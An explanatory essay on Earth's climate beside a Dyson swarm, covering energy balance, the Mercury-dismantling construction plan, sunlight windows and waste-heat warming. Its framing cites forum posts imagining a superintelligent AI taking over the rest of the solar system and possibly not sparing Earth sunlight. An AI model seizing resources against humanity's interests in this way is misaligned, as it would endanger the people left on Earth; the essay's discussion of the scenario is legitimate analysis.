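# Can Earth stay habitable beside a Dyson swarm, and for how long?

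## The question and Earth's energy balance

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical set of very many separate solar collectors around a star, which together capture much of its light. In writing about the far future, it usually belongs to a civilisation that has expanded beyond planets, often one of machines or digital minds. Some writers would leave Earth to biological humans and give that civilisation the rest of the solar system, so the two would share the Sun.

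In the LessWrong forum post *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, Raemon asked how badly off Earth would be, and how soon, if a moderately "nice" AI left it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into a Dyson sphere. Raemon broke this into smaller questions: what efficient collectors would consist of, how much of the solar system (gas giants included) could become collectors, how long the work would take, and how far the pieces would sit from the Sun and from each other. Raemon accepted a commenter's point that an AI nice enough to spare Earth could probably redirect sunlight to it easily, but still wanted to know the physical limits. Those limits matter because leaving Earth untouched would not protect anyone on it if the swarm made the planet freeze or overheat.

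### The reserve and its neighbours

Here, an "Earth reserve" means Earth kept for biological humans while others use the rest of the solar system. The "neighbours" are whoever builds and runs the industry there. They might be AIs, uploaded minds or other humans, and the physics is the same in each case.

The idea has a small philosophical literature. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and using the rest of the accessible cosmos for "radical optimization", which means rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible, for example by turning a planet into a giant mind. The forerunners they name include Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1998), in which AIs and enhanced humans pursue their goals away from Earth and ordinary humans keep the planet. A forum post, *Sanctuary for Humans*, makes a similar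 proposal on the grounds that people who know they have a safe place to live will think more clearly about what to do with everything else.

Neither proposal specifies where the border lies. Baum and Owe leave it as a variable and point out that even a reserve the size of the Milky Way would leave almost all of the accessible cosmos for other uses. The forum post refers to walling off "the Earth, or the Solar system". The choice may be a detail for the ethics, but it determines nearly everything about the physics. If the border encloses the whole solar system, nobody puts collectors around the Sun, and the main long-term threat from space is the Sun's slow brightening. Raemon's version is the hard one because the border runs close around Earth and the neighbours own the space between Earth and the Sun.

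### What a Dyson swarm is

The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), a paper about looking for aliens. He reasoned that a technical species would keep growing until it ran out of matter and energy, and he used our solar system as the model. Growth of 1% a year multiplies an industry by 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Taking apart a planet like Jupiter needs as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would make a layer two to three metres thick. Dyson expected the result to look like a dark object with a surface at 200 to 300 K, glowing in the far infrared at wavelengths around 10 microns. He said explicitly that he was not predicting this for our own system.

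The paper uses the terms "shell" and "artificial biosphere", and many readers pictured a solid ball. Later that year, in a reply to letters, Dyson called a solid shell mechanically impossible and said that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". *Dyson Spheres*, a review by Wright (2020), explains why a solid shell would fail. Gravity exerts no net pull between a uniform shell and a star inside it, so nothing keeps the shell centred, and it can drift until it hits the star. The shell would also buckle unless its material were about nine orders of magnitude stiffer than carbyne, the strongest material known. Separate collectors avoid both problems by orbiting the star as planets do. "Dyson sphere" is still the general name, and Wright uses it for any collection of artificial material around a star that gives off a lot of waste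 heat.

The neighbours could surround the Sun with a dense swarm without using Earth, so a shortage of matter would not protect Earth. Sandberg, in *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, cautions that Dyson's thick layer is probably an overestimate, since Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, which make poor building material. He counts the rocky planets, the Moon and the asteroids instead, and gets about 42 kg for each square metre of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth makes up half of that mass. Subtracting it leaves about 21 kg per square metre, roughly twice the weight of an ordinary rooftop solar panel of the same area, without using any material from the outer planets.

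How much light the swarm catches depends on how well the collectors keep out of each other's way. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) brackets the answer. If no collector ever shades another, a swarm at distance R catches all the light once its total area A reaches 4πR², the area of a complete sphere. If the collectors follow random orbits that avoid collisions but not shading, the share they catch is

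1 − e^(−τ), where τ = A / 4πR².

With the area of one full sphere, the random swarm has a τ of 1 and catches 63% of the light. To catch 99%, it needs 4.6 times that area. Raemon's title question therefore has no single answer, because the coverage depends on how much area the builders choose to add.

Whatever the coverage, the captured energy has to go somewhere. Machines can use sunlight to compute or to move things, but use does not make energy disappear. Wright's accounting is that, over long periods, the energy a swarm absorbs, plus any it generates itself, must equal the heat it radiates plus whatever it sends away in deliberate beams such as lasers. Storage is too small to matter beside the output of a star. Most uses end in waste heat, and the heat leaves as infrared. For a complete sphere that radiates everything from its outer surface, the temperature follows from

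T = (L / 4πR²σ)^(1/4),

where L is the Sun's power output and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, which links the temperature of a surface to the energy it radiates. At Earth's distance this comes to 394 K, hotter than boiling water. At twice the distance it is 278 K, inside Dyson's range.

A swarm changes Earth's energy budget in a way that depends on its position. An inner swarm, closer to the Sun than Earth is (the kind that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg later sketched, built from Mercury), absorbs visible light that would have reached Earth and sends infrared outwards in its place. An outer swarm doesn't block sunlight, but part of its waste heat radiates back inwards onto Earth.

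### Earth's energy balance

Earth gains energy almost entirely as sunlight and loses it almost entirely as infrared. Its temperature settles where the gain and the loss match, and a few lines of arithmetic give a rough estimate of that temperature.

The Sun emits about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, a value that Harvard Energy Journal Club's *Dyson Spheres and Other Megastructures* (2023) takes from a NASA fact sheet. Earth orbits about 150 million km from the Sun, a distance called one astronomical unit (AU). At that distance, the Sun's power is spread over a sphere with an area of 2.81 × 10²³ square metres, so a square metre that directly faces the Sun receives about 1,361 watts, which is called the insolation.

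Earth does not face the Sun squarely everywhere. It catches light with the area of its disc, πr², but has a surface of 4πr², half of it in the dark at any moment. Dividing by four gives an average of 340 W/m² over the globe. Clouds, ice, bright ground and the air itself reflect about 30% of that back to space, and Earth absorbs the remaining 240 W/m² or so. (Sandberg's FAQ has Earth reflecting 37%. That is probably the geometric albedo, which measures how bright a planet looks when lit from directly behind the observer. It is the wrong quantity for an energy budget and would make the result below about 7 K too cold.)

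A body that radiates perfectly at temperature T loses σT⁴ watts from each square metre. Setting loss equal to gain:

σT⁴ = S(1 − a) / 4

Here S is the insolation and a is the fraction of it that Earth reflects. The solution, 255 K (−18 °C), is Earth's effective temperature, at which the planet radiates as much energy as it absorbs.

The surface is much warmer than that, about 288 K (15 °C), because of the greenhouse effect. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and some other gases let most sunlight through but absorb infrared rising from the surface and send part of it back down. The radiation that escapes to space comes mostly from air several kilometres up, where the temperature is around 255 K, some 33 K colder than the ground.

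A Dyson swarm can lower S by blocking sunlight. Infrared from the swarm and heat released by industry on Earth add another term to the equation, and Earth's temperature depends on the total of absorbed sunlight and this added heat.

### What a 1% change does

Because the loss grows with the fourth power of temperature, the temperature moves only with the fourth root of the energy absorbed. For small changes this becomes a simple rule:

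ΔT / T = ¼ × ΔF / F

where F is the absorbed energy per square metre. A 1% change in F shifts the temperature by a quarter of 1%. Applied to the effective temperature of 255 K, that is 0.64 K. If the surface changes in the same proportion, its 288 K gives 0.72 K. A fair working figure is 0.6 to 0.7 K for each 1% of absorbed energy, and 1% is about 2.4 W/m². Larger changes need the full fourth root:

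| Change in absorbed energy | Effective temperature | Shift, before feedbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −50% | 214 K | −40 K |
| −10% | 248 K | −6.6 K |
| −1% | 254 K | −0.6 K |
| +1% | 255 K | +0.6 K |
| +10% | 261 K | +6.1 K |

These are equilibrium values, the temperatures at which Earth would settle. The oceans store so much heat that the last part of the adjustment would take centuries.

These figures are also too small, because the climate reacts to its own changes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Both feedbacks work in reverse when the planet cools. Clouds also respond, though their effect is the least certain. For a climate like today's, most estimates put the total temperature change at two to three times the figure without feedbacks, so a 1% change in energy would end nearer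 1.3 to 2 K. Swarm builders who wanted to keep Earth's climate as it is would therefore have to take care over changes as small as 1% of the planet's energy.

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that a sphere of solar cells could coexist with life on Earth, and keep its cells cool enough to work well, only if it extended beyond Earth's orbit. Even then, it would warm the planet enough to require temperature control. A partial sphere at 2.13 AU that turned 4% of the Sun's power into electricity would warm Earth by less than 3 K. By the rule above, and without feedbacks, 3 K corresponds to between 4% and 5% more absorbed energy. That would be a serious change in climate but far from enough to sterilise the planet, so the meaning of "habitable" matters.

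### What "habitable" requires

Astronomers often call a planet habitable if liquid water could last on its surface. A reserve for people also needs visible light for photosynthesis, breathable air, and land where people can survive the heat outdoors.

To stay habitable, Earth needs visible light as well as enough total energy. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* separates the sunlight that crops, wild organisms and solar panels use from the light that only warms the ground or reflects back into space. Infrared from a swarm could replace the warming but could not drive photosynthesis, because a photon at Dyson's wavelength of 10 microns carries only about one fifteenth of the energy of a red photon that chlorophyll absorbs. Forests would die on a planet warmed only by waste heat, even if it had open oceans and an average temperature of 15 °C.

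Photosynthesis, which needs light, keeps oxygen in the atmosphere over the long run. Plants also need carbon dioxide, which can run short while the temperature is still comfortable. As the Sun brightens, the weathering of rocks tends to draw carbon dioxide out of the air. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) reports on models in which, under some assumptions about weathering, the decline in carbon dioxide slows or even reverses for a time as plants grow less. Land plants may then last until heat kills them. Whether heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide comes first affects how long a reserve could last without help.

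Land can become too hot for people even when the oceans are in no danger. Humans cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is both humid and close to skin temperature, around 35 °C. Large regions could pass that point for part of the year while the global average temperature was still mild.

Well beyond that, two climate states would end habitability for nearly everything. Today a cold layer high in the atmosphere freezes water out of rising air, which keeps the upper atmosphere dry. In a moist greenhouse, the climate is hot enough for water vapour to get past this layer. Ultraviolet light then splits the water molecules, the hydrogen escapes to space, and the planet slowly loses its oceans. In a runaway greenhouse, the air holds so much vapour that the infrared escaping to space reaches a limit. If the planet absorbs more energy than that limit, warming the surface no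 longer increases the heat lost to space, and the temperature climbs until the oceans have evaporated. The quarter-of-1% rule does not apply in this state, because it depends on a warmer Earth always radiating more.

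## Keeping direct sunlight on Earth

An inner swarm shades Earth whenever its collectors pass between the planet and the Sun. How much sunlight Earth loses, and how suddenly, depends on how fast the builders add collectors and whether they leave a gap in the swarm.

### Mirrors from Mercury

The best-known construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper about colonising other galaxies. They calculated that launching probes at every galaxy within reach would take the energy the Sun emits in about six hours. To collect it, they proposed a swarm of very large, light mirrors that would focus sunlight onto heat engines, perhaps combined with solar cells, to produce useful work.

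The material for the mirrors would come from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's average distance from the Sun (58 million km, or 0.39 AU), gives 3.92 kg per square metre. In iron, that is a sheet half a millimetre thick, far more than a mirror needs. Armstrong and Sandberg expected a film nearer a thousandth of a millimetre, supported by struts. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk covering the same plan, Armstrong called taking planets apart the conservative assumption and said the daring one was that super-materials would make it unnecessary.

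The plan is fast because of a feedback loop. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space with electromagnetic catapults called mass drivers. The rock becomes solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the light striking a collector becomes usable power, and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. They also assume that it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

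They concede that later collectors would be harder to place among the earlier ones, and that cooling the planet's core during the digging is a concern. They also argue that the details matter little once growth is exponential. A simple model of the same loop supports this, since the job takes a little over fifty years even with a tenth as much energy for lifting. The most important assumption is full automation. Machines have to run and copy the whole chain of mines, refineries and launchers, and the slowest-growing link limits how fast the whole chain can grow.

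### The last few years

When the last rock leaves Mercury in year 31, less than 1% of the mirrors are in place. This is because there is a five-year delay between mining and placement, and near the end the loop almost triples the swarm every year. The last mirrors reach their orbits in about year 36.

The table shows how much light is lost at different times before completion, assuming that rate. It gives one figure for collectors that never shade each other and another for collectors on random orbits.

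| Year | Mirror area, as a share of a full sphere | Light lost, no overlap | Light lost, random orbits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 32 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 33 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 34 | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| 35 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 36 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle. The dimming would pass that level around year 30, when satellites could measure it but nobody on the ground would notice. Six years later Earth would be dark, or would have about a third of its sunlight left if the mirrors overlapped at random. Builders could capture that last third too, because half of Mercury, made into film as thin as Armstrong and Sandberg expected, would cover the sphere hundreds of times if none of it went into struts.

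These figures are averages over all directions, and the early swarm might not spread evenly. The orbits that take the least energy to reach from Mercury lie in Mercury's orbital plane, which is tilted 7° from Earth's. Seen from Earth, a thin ring there would cross the face of the Sun for about a week in May and another in November, when Mercury itself sometimes transits the Sun. The dimming could be far greater than the average in those weeks, and there would be none for the rest of the year.

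Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, designed a much smaller swarm to supply 18.5 terawatts, the world's energy use in 2019. Its 5.5 billion mirrors, each 20 metres across, orbit Mars at a height of 55 km and reflect sunlight to stations on the Martian surface, which send power to Earth. Mars is farther from the Sun than Earth is, so the mirrors never come between Earth and the Sun. In Smith's model, the swarm reaches that output in 47 years if 90% of its power goes back into construction, in 60 years at 70%, and in 83 years at 50%.

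The abstract gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74–2.77% of the Sun's output, which would make it enormous. The body of the paper shows that this is the share of the collected light that arrives on Earth as power. By Smith's own figures the mirrors intercept about two trillionths of the Sun's output. (The number of mirrors is probably too high as well. Smith puts Mars at 1.88 AU, which is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The planet's average distance is 1.52 AU, where sunlight is half as strong again as he assumes, and about 3.6 billion mirrors would be enough.)

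The difference in pace comes mainly from the launchers. Smith has each mass driver launch one mirror every five seconds and adds one driver a year. With only one driver, the swarm did not reach its target within 125 years, however much power he reinvested. Armstrong and Sandberg let launching capacity grow with the power supply, so their swarm reaches more than a trillion times as much power in less time. We can therefore learn little from a small, slow-growing swarm about how much warning Earth would get from one whose factories could copy themselves.

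### Life without light

According to *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), a Dyson sphere would move entropy production (roughly, the degrading of useful energy into heat) from Earth to somewhere nearer the Sun. Less energy would reach Earth's surface, and other life there would be much less likely to survive.

Without sunlight, photosynthesis would stop even if the swarm's infrared kept the planet warm or made it too hot, the danger in the headline of Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Most crops and the microscopic algae that feed most ocean life would die off within weeks. Large trees could live for months or longer on stored sugar. Animals would starve as their food ran out, and humanity's grain stocks would last only a few months.

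Without sunlight, people would run out of food long before they ran out of oxygen. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg of oxygen, and the decay of every living thing and all the organic matter in the soil would use up less than 1% of it. Eight billion people consume food energy at a rate of about one terawatt. If 1% of the electricity used by lamps ended up as edible calories, growing that food indoors would take around 100 terawatts, five times the world's total energy use in 2019. A rich civilisation could supply this and keep some people alive in the dark, but the forests and the oceans would be lost.

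If the Sun dimmed gradually, cold would ruin harvests before lack of light did, unless infrared replaced the lost heat. Leaves in full sun often have more light than they can use, so losing 10% of sunlight would slow growth only moderately. The same loss would cool the planet by 6 or 7 K before feedbacks, about the difference between the last ice age and the preindustrial climate.

### How wide the window has to be

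Earth's disc covers 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a sphere with a radius of 1 AU, so it intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If the Sun were a point source, the neighbours could keep Earth in full sunlight by leaving only that fraction of the swarm open, in a gap that followed Earth around the Sun. A permanent empty band along Earth's orbital plane, just wide enough for Earth as seen from the Sun, would take up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere.

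Both figures are far too small because they come from treating the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and every place on the day side receives light from its whole disc. At Mercury's distance, a hole sized for a point source would be less than 5,000 km across. An observer on Earth would see only one part in 30,000 of the Sun's disc through it, and noon would be about a dozen times as bright as full moonlight. The narrow band would show only a thin line across the Sun and let through less than 1% of normal sunlight. Neither would provide enough light for forests and crops to survive.

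To keep the whole Sun in view from the whole day side, the neighbours have to clear a long tapering funnel, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At a distance of x AU from the Sun, its radius is

r = R☉(1 − x) + R⊕x,

where R☉ is the Sun's radius (696,000 km) and R⊕ is Earth's (6,371 km). For a swarm at distance d from the Sun, a gap that moves with Earth takes up (r/2d)² of the sphere, and a permanent band takes up r/d.

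| Position of the swarm | Radius of the gap | Moving gap, share of sphere | Permanent band, share of sphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten solar radii (0.047 AU) | 664,000 km | 0.23% | 9.5% |
| Mercury's distance (0.387 AU) | 429,000 km | 0.0014% | 0.74% |
| Venus's distance (0.723 AU) | 197,000 km | 0.00008% | 0.18% |

At Mercury's distance, the moving gap is therefore about 30,000 times as large as the point-source estimate, and the band is more than 170 times as large. Both are still small compared with the swarm. A swarm very close to the Sun would have to leave a larger share of its sphere empty. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) puts its swarm at ten solar radii, to heat the Sun's surface and drive matter off it. An empty band there would take up nearly a tenth of the sphere.

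### The light that misses Earth

About 5 × 10²¹ watts of sunlight would pass through the moving gap at Mercury's distance, and Earth would intercept one part in 30,000. The rest would miss the planet, because the light would cover a disc about 4.4 million km wide at Earth's distance.

Other collectors could pick up nearly all the light that passes through the hole but misses Earth. Because the funnel narrows towards Earth, collectors outside its walls can gather light without dimming the Sun for anyone on the planet. The simplest arrangement would be a patch of collectors just beyond Earth, moving around the Sun at the same rate. It would need no hole because it would sit behind the planet, and its area would be about 0.04% of the main swarm's. With enough of these collectors, the fraction of the Sun's output that the neighbours lose would shrink towards the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that lands on Earth.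 The 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ figure is therefore a fair measure of the energy Earth uses, while the larger figures measure the hole in the inner swarm.

A ring just outside Earth's orbit could catch all the light passing through a permanent band, but it would need about a tenth of the main swarm's area to provide less than 1% more power. Many builders would probably choose not to collect that light.

### Holding the window open

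Collectors on free orbits around the Sun cannot leave a permanently clear band for Earth's sunlight. Every such orbit lies in a plane that passes through the Sun's centre, as does Earth's. Each collector therefore either stays in Earth's orbital plane or crosses it twice per orbit, however steeply its path tilts. This rules out what seems the safest choice, since with a permanent band Earth would never depend on a collector moving out of the way in time.

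Very light mirrors can avoid this problem. Sunlight pushes on a mirror, and if the mirror is light enough, the push can hold its whole orbit above or below the Sun's centre. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests using these orbits to reduce collisions, because their planes can be parallel. The same arrangement could leave an empty layer for Earth. But a perfect flat mirror at Mercury's distance must weigh less than about 80 g per square metre just to clear the edge of the band, and the Mercury plan averages 3.92 kg per square metre. Iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which weighs 8 g per square metre without struts, could hold an orbit no more than a few degrees from Earth's plane. Covering the regions above the Sun's poles requires mirrors of about 1.5 g per square metre. A swarm with a completely empty band and mirrors everywhere else therefore needs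 material several times lighter than the film Armstrong and Sandberg had in mind.

Heavier collectors have to avoid shading Earth, either by changing course or by turning. Armstrong and Sandberg note that their collectors would have ample energy for minor course corrections to avoid collisions, but avoiding Earth's sunlight would take a larger correction. A collector that orbits in Earth's plane passes the gap every 116 days, and it would have to change its velocity by about 350 metres per second to pass over the edge. It would be much easier to turn the collector, because a thin mirror that stays edge-on to Earth while it crosses the gap casts almost no shadow, and the crossing takes only a few hours. A collector on a randomly tilted orbit would have to do this about once in thirty years, and the swarm would lose 0.0014% of its collecting time.

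Careful timing could spare most collectors even that. At 0.397 AU, slightly outside Mercury's average distance, an orbit takes exactly a quarter of a year, so a collector crosses Earth's plane at the same places on the same dates every year. If its orbit is tilted steeply enough, the builders only have to choose crossing dates more than about half a day from when Earth lines up with the crossing point. This doesn't work for orbits near Earth's plane, because a collector there overtakes Earth every four months whatever the schedule.

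The neighbours could also close the window and send light to Earth some other way. Mirrors would not help much, because no arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make sunlight look brighter than the Sun's surface. To give Earth normal daylight, mirrors would have to fill as much of the sky as the Sun does. At Mercury's distance they would need to be about 850,000 km across, almost the size of the window they would replace. Smaller mirrors near Earth would work only if sunlight reached them, which would require a window elsewhere in the swarm.

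Lasers avoid that limit because they can send a narrow beam across the solar system from a small aperture. If a third of the collected energy became light aimed at Earth, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. Even at the efficiency of Smith's chain of mirrors, power stations and relays, it would take no more than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The beams could also carry only the visible wavelengths that plants use, which hold a little under half of sunlight's energy, and leave the warming to infrared. Artificial daylight might therefore take less energy from the swarm than a simple gap whose stray light nobody collects. However, Earth would depend on lasers that somebody else controls, and would lose its daylight as soon as they failed.

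### How a window closes

A gap that depends on collectors turning edge-on is nearly as fragile. If the neighbours lost control of the whole swarm and the collectors kept facing the Sun, they would drift into the gap and fill it within a few hours. Earth would then receive only the share of sunlight that the swarm lets through in other directions. That share is 37% if the collectors are on random orbits and their total area equals one full sphere around the Sun, or 1% if the swarm is thick enough to catch the other 99%.

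Slow failure is harder to notice. Collectors break, lose contact or run out of propellant, and a dead one no longer turns aside, so the number blocking Earth's light grows with the number adrift. In a swarm with one full sphere of area, dead collectors making up 1% of the total block about 1% of Earth's sunlight. In the thicker swarm that catches 99% of the light, a dead 0.2% blocks about as much. Timed orbits give more warning. A dead mirror with the weight assumed in the Mercury plan, tumbling and no longer pushed steadily by sunlight, would run ahead of its timetable by up to about a million kilometres a year. Most would take decades to drift into the wrong slot.

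Several works on large swarms doubt that anyone could keep up the steering. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* accepts that a swarm could be built within decades but warns that the active guidance it needs may make it infeasible to maintain over long periods. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on swarms around black holes, lists station keeping (regular corrections that hold an object in its assigned orbit), debris control and the repair of eroded surfaces among the requirements. These warnings concern the swarm's survival. Keeping a window open for Earth sets a stricter standard, because losing 1% of the collectors barely affects the power supply but changes Earth's climate if they are left drifting.

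Better design would help. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* finds that reflecting discs with the right weight and orbit can hold their positions without constant steering. Collectors could also fold up when they lost contact, so that they would block less of Earth's sunlight. Neither measure removes a mirror that has broken up, and *Ground to Dust* (2025) points out that surrounding a star would take an astronomical number of elements. A full sphere at Mercury's distance would need 4 × 10¹⁶ mirrors of one square kilometre each. If one in a thousand failed each year, the neighbours would have to clear away about 40 trillion dead mirrors annually, each within ten years of its failure, to keep Earth's loss below 1%. In the thicker swarm, they would have about two years for each.

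## Waste heat from the swarm and from industry on Earth

A swarm in steady use gives off nearly as much energy as it takes in. If its collectors closed in front of the Sun, Earth would lose its daylight but still receive about the same power as infrared, so it would not cool towards the few kelvin of empty space. Overheating is the likelier danger for an Earth kept as a reserve, and leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight makes it worse.

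### Where the captured energy goes

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collectors lose two thirds of the light as heat during conversion, and the usable third also becomes heat after it is used. Erasing information in a computer releases at least a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, and a biosphere's activity ends up as heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* treats computation and biospheres separately from "traditional" work, which carries energy out of the sphere.

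The swarm's operators could export energy by launching probes or sending laser beams to other stars. If they exported all the usable power, a third of the captured light, Earth would receive two thirds of the infrared calculated below. Lifting rock out of a planet's gravity during construction also stores part of the energy used. In the Mercury plan, lifting takes a tenth of the usable power, about 3% of the captured light, and stops once the planet has been dismantled. Some designs for giant computers, called "Matrioshka brains", nest several shells, each running on the heat of the one inside it. This doesn't reduce the total heat released, since every shell passes on as much energy as it receives, at a lower temperature.

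### Infrared from an inner swarm

Suppose a complete swarm with no window surrounds the Sun at Mercury's distance. Its outer surfaces settle at about 633 K, too cool to glow visibly, so from Earth it looks like a dark disc 45° wide. At Earth's distance, its infrared has an intensity of 1,361 W/m², the same as sunlight today. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but very little thermal infrared. If Earth absorbs all of the infrared, the average power it absorbs rises from 240 to 340 W/m², and its effective temperature from 255 K to 278 K.

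The ground would probably get colder all the same. Greenhouse gases, which let most sunlight through, would absorb much of the swarm's infrared before it reached the ground. A rough model treats the atmosphere as a single layer that absorbs the same share of all infrared, whichever way it travels. With that share set to reproduce today's 288 K, the surface temperature T follows from

σT⁴ = 1.64 F_sun + F_IR,

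where F_sun is the absorbed sunlight and F_IR the infrared from the swarm, both averaged over the globe. The greenhouse effect amplifies the sunlight but not the infrared. With no sunlight and 340 W/m² of infrared, the surface averages 278 K, or 5 °C. That is 10 K below today's average and colder than the last ice age. Ice would not reinforce the cooling as it usually does, because snow absorbs nearly all thermal infrared, however white it looks.

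A half-built swarm without a window would therefore change the temperature much less than the loss of sunlight suggests, and its builders could block most of Earth's daylight without ever freezing the planet. If the swarm blocked 10% of the light, that loss alone would cool Earth by 6 or 7 K. In the one-layer model, the swarm's infrared offsets most of this cooling, and the surface cools by only about 1 K.

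### A window alone overheats Earth

The usual proposal for sparing Earth is to leave a gap in the swarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this in a post republished by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organization he co-founded. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) estimates that a gap giving Earth "some sunlight not transformed to infrared" would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a superintelligence's income. This figure is the share of the Sun's light that lands on Earth, and it leaves out the infrared that would keep arriving from the rest of the swarm.

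With its sunlight restored, Earth would absorb 240 W/m² from the Sun and 340 W/m² from the swarm, which gives an effective temperature of 318 K. The one-layer model gives a surface temperature of about 337 K, or 64 °C. If the surface warmed in the same proportion as the effective temperature, it would reach 360 K. Neither figure includes feedbacks, and both are hot enough for a moist greenhouse. Models usually place the runaway limit between 280 and 300 W/m² of absorbed energy, about half of what Earth would absorb in this case. That limit assumes sunlight, which heats the atmosphere from below, so it may not apply exactly to the swarm's infrared, but Earth would exceed it by a very large margin.

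A partial swarm would cause the same problem early. If an inner swarm leaves Earth in full sunlight and sends its heat evenly in all directions, it can capture only 3.4% of the Sun's light before it raises Earth's effective temperature by 3 K. The one-layer model allows about 5% before the surface warms by 3 K. To hold the change in Earth's energy to 1%, the swarm has to capture less than 0.7% of the Sun's light. At the growth rate of the Mercury plan, it would pass that level about four years before completion, so its builders would need a way to direct the heat away from Earth by then.

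### Heat from an outer swarm

A swarm outside Earth's orbit does not block sunlight, but a closed one heats Earth with infrared. Each square metre of a shell R AU from the Sun has to radiate 1,361/R² watts outwards to get rid of the Sun's output. The inside of the shell is at least as warm as the outside, and its infrared reaches Earth from every direction, day and night. Every square metre of Earth therefore receives the full 1,361/R² watts of extra heat, without the division by four that applies to sunlight.

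| Distance of the closed shell | Extra infrared, W/m² | Earth's effective temperature | Warming, before feedbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just outside Earth's orbit | 1,361 | 410 K | 155 K |
| 2 AU | 340 | 318 K | 63 K |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter's distance) | 50 | 267 K | 12 K |
| 11 AU (beyond Saturn) | 11 | 258 K | 3 K |
| 24 AU (beyond Uranus) | 2.4 | 255 K | 0.6 K |

At the smallest distance, Earth gets hotter than the 394 K shell because it must radiate away both sunlight and the shell's infrared. A closed shell has to lie about 11 AU from the Sun to keep the warming below 3 K, and about 24 AU to stay within the 1% margin.

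Dyson's own shell would have made Earth uninhabitable. His paper puts it at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, where the builders would have a comfortable surface at 278 K. Earth, inside the shell, would receive as much infrared as it would from a complete inner swarm with a window. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) describes the shell as lying at about 1 AU with a temperature of 200 to 300 K, but a closed shell is that cool only between 1.7 and 3.9 AU.

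### The solar-cell sphere

Peters used detailed balance to calculate the temperature of a sphere made of solar cells. This method sets the radiation a cell absorbs equal to the radiation it emits plus the electricity it delivers. He told pv magazine that he had found no scientific literature on solar-cell Dyson spheres, and that he meant the study partly as a comment on climate change.

Solar cells work badly when hot, and semiconductors radiate heat poorly, so Peters gives the sphere a black outer layer that radiates into space. According to pv magazine, the best cells have a band gap (the smallest photon energy they can turn into electricity) near 1.3 electronvolts. At 1 AU they would run at around 400 K and could convert at most 25% of the light. A smaller sphere would either be too hot to work well or take too much of Earth's sunlight.

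Universe Today reports that Earth would warm by 140 K inside a complete sphere. This is about the difference between the 394 K of a closed shell at 1 AU and Earth's effective temperature of 255 K, so Peters may have assumed that Earth takes on the temperature of the shell. Adding sunlight gives the 155 K in the table above. Either way, the oceans would boil or come close to it. pv magazine nevertheless reports that Peters concluded a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life, but it leaves out the temperature control that his abstract calls for.

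The partial swarm that Peters proposes at 2.13 AU has to cover 22% of a sphere of that radius to turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. It needs 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, or about 0.46 kg per square metre, which is equivalent to a sheet a fifth of a millimetre thick. Silicon makes up roughly a sixth of a rocky planet's mass, so the builders would have to process about 8 × 10²³ kg of rock, somewhat more than the combined mass of Mars and the Moon.

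A crude estimate of the warming comes out higher than his figure of less than 3 K. Each square metre of panel at 2.13 AU receives 300 W of sunlight and turns 18% of it into electricity. If the remaining 246 W leaves equally from both faces, 123 W goes inwards. The panels fill 22% of Earth's sky, so Earth receives 27 W/m², which raises its effective temperature by about 7 K. The one-layer model gives 5 K at the surface. If the neighbours also use the electricity inside the swarm, the 7 K becomes 8 K. (The panels would heat each other slightly too, which this ignores.)

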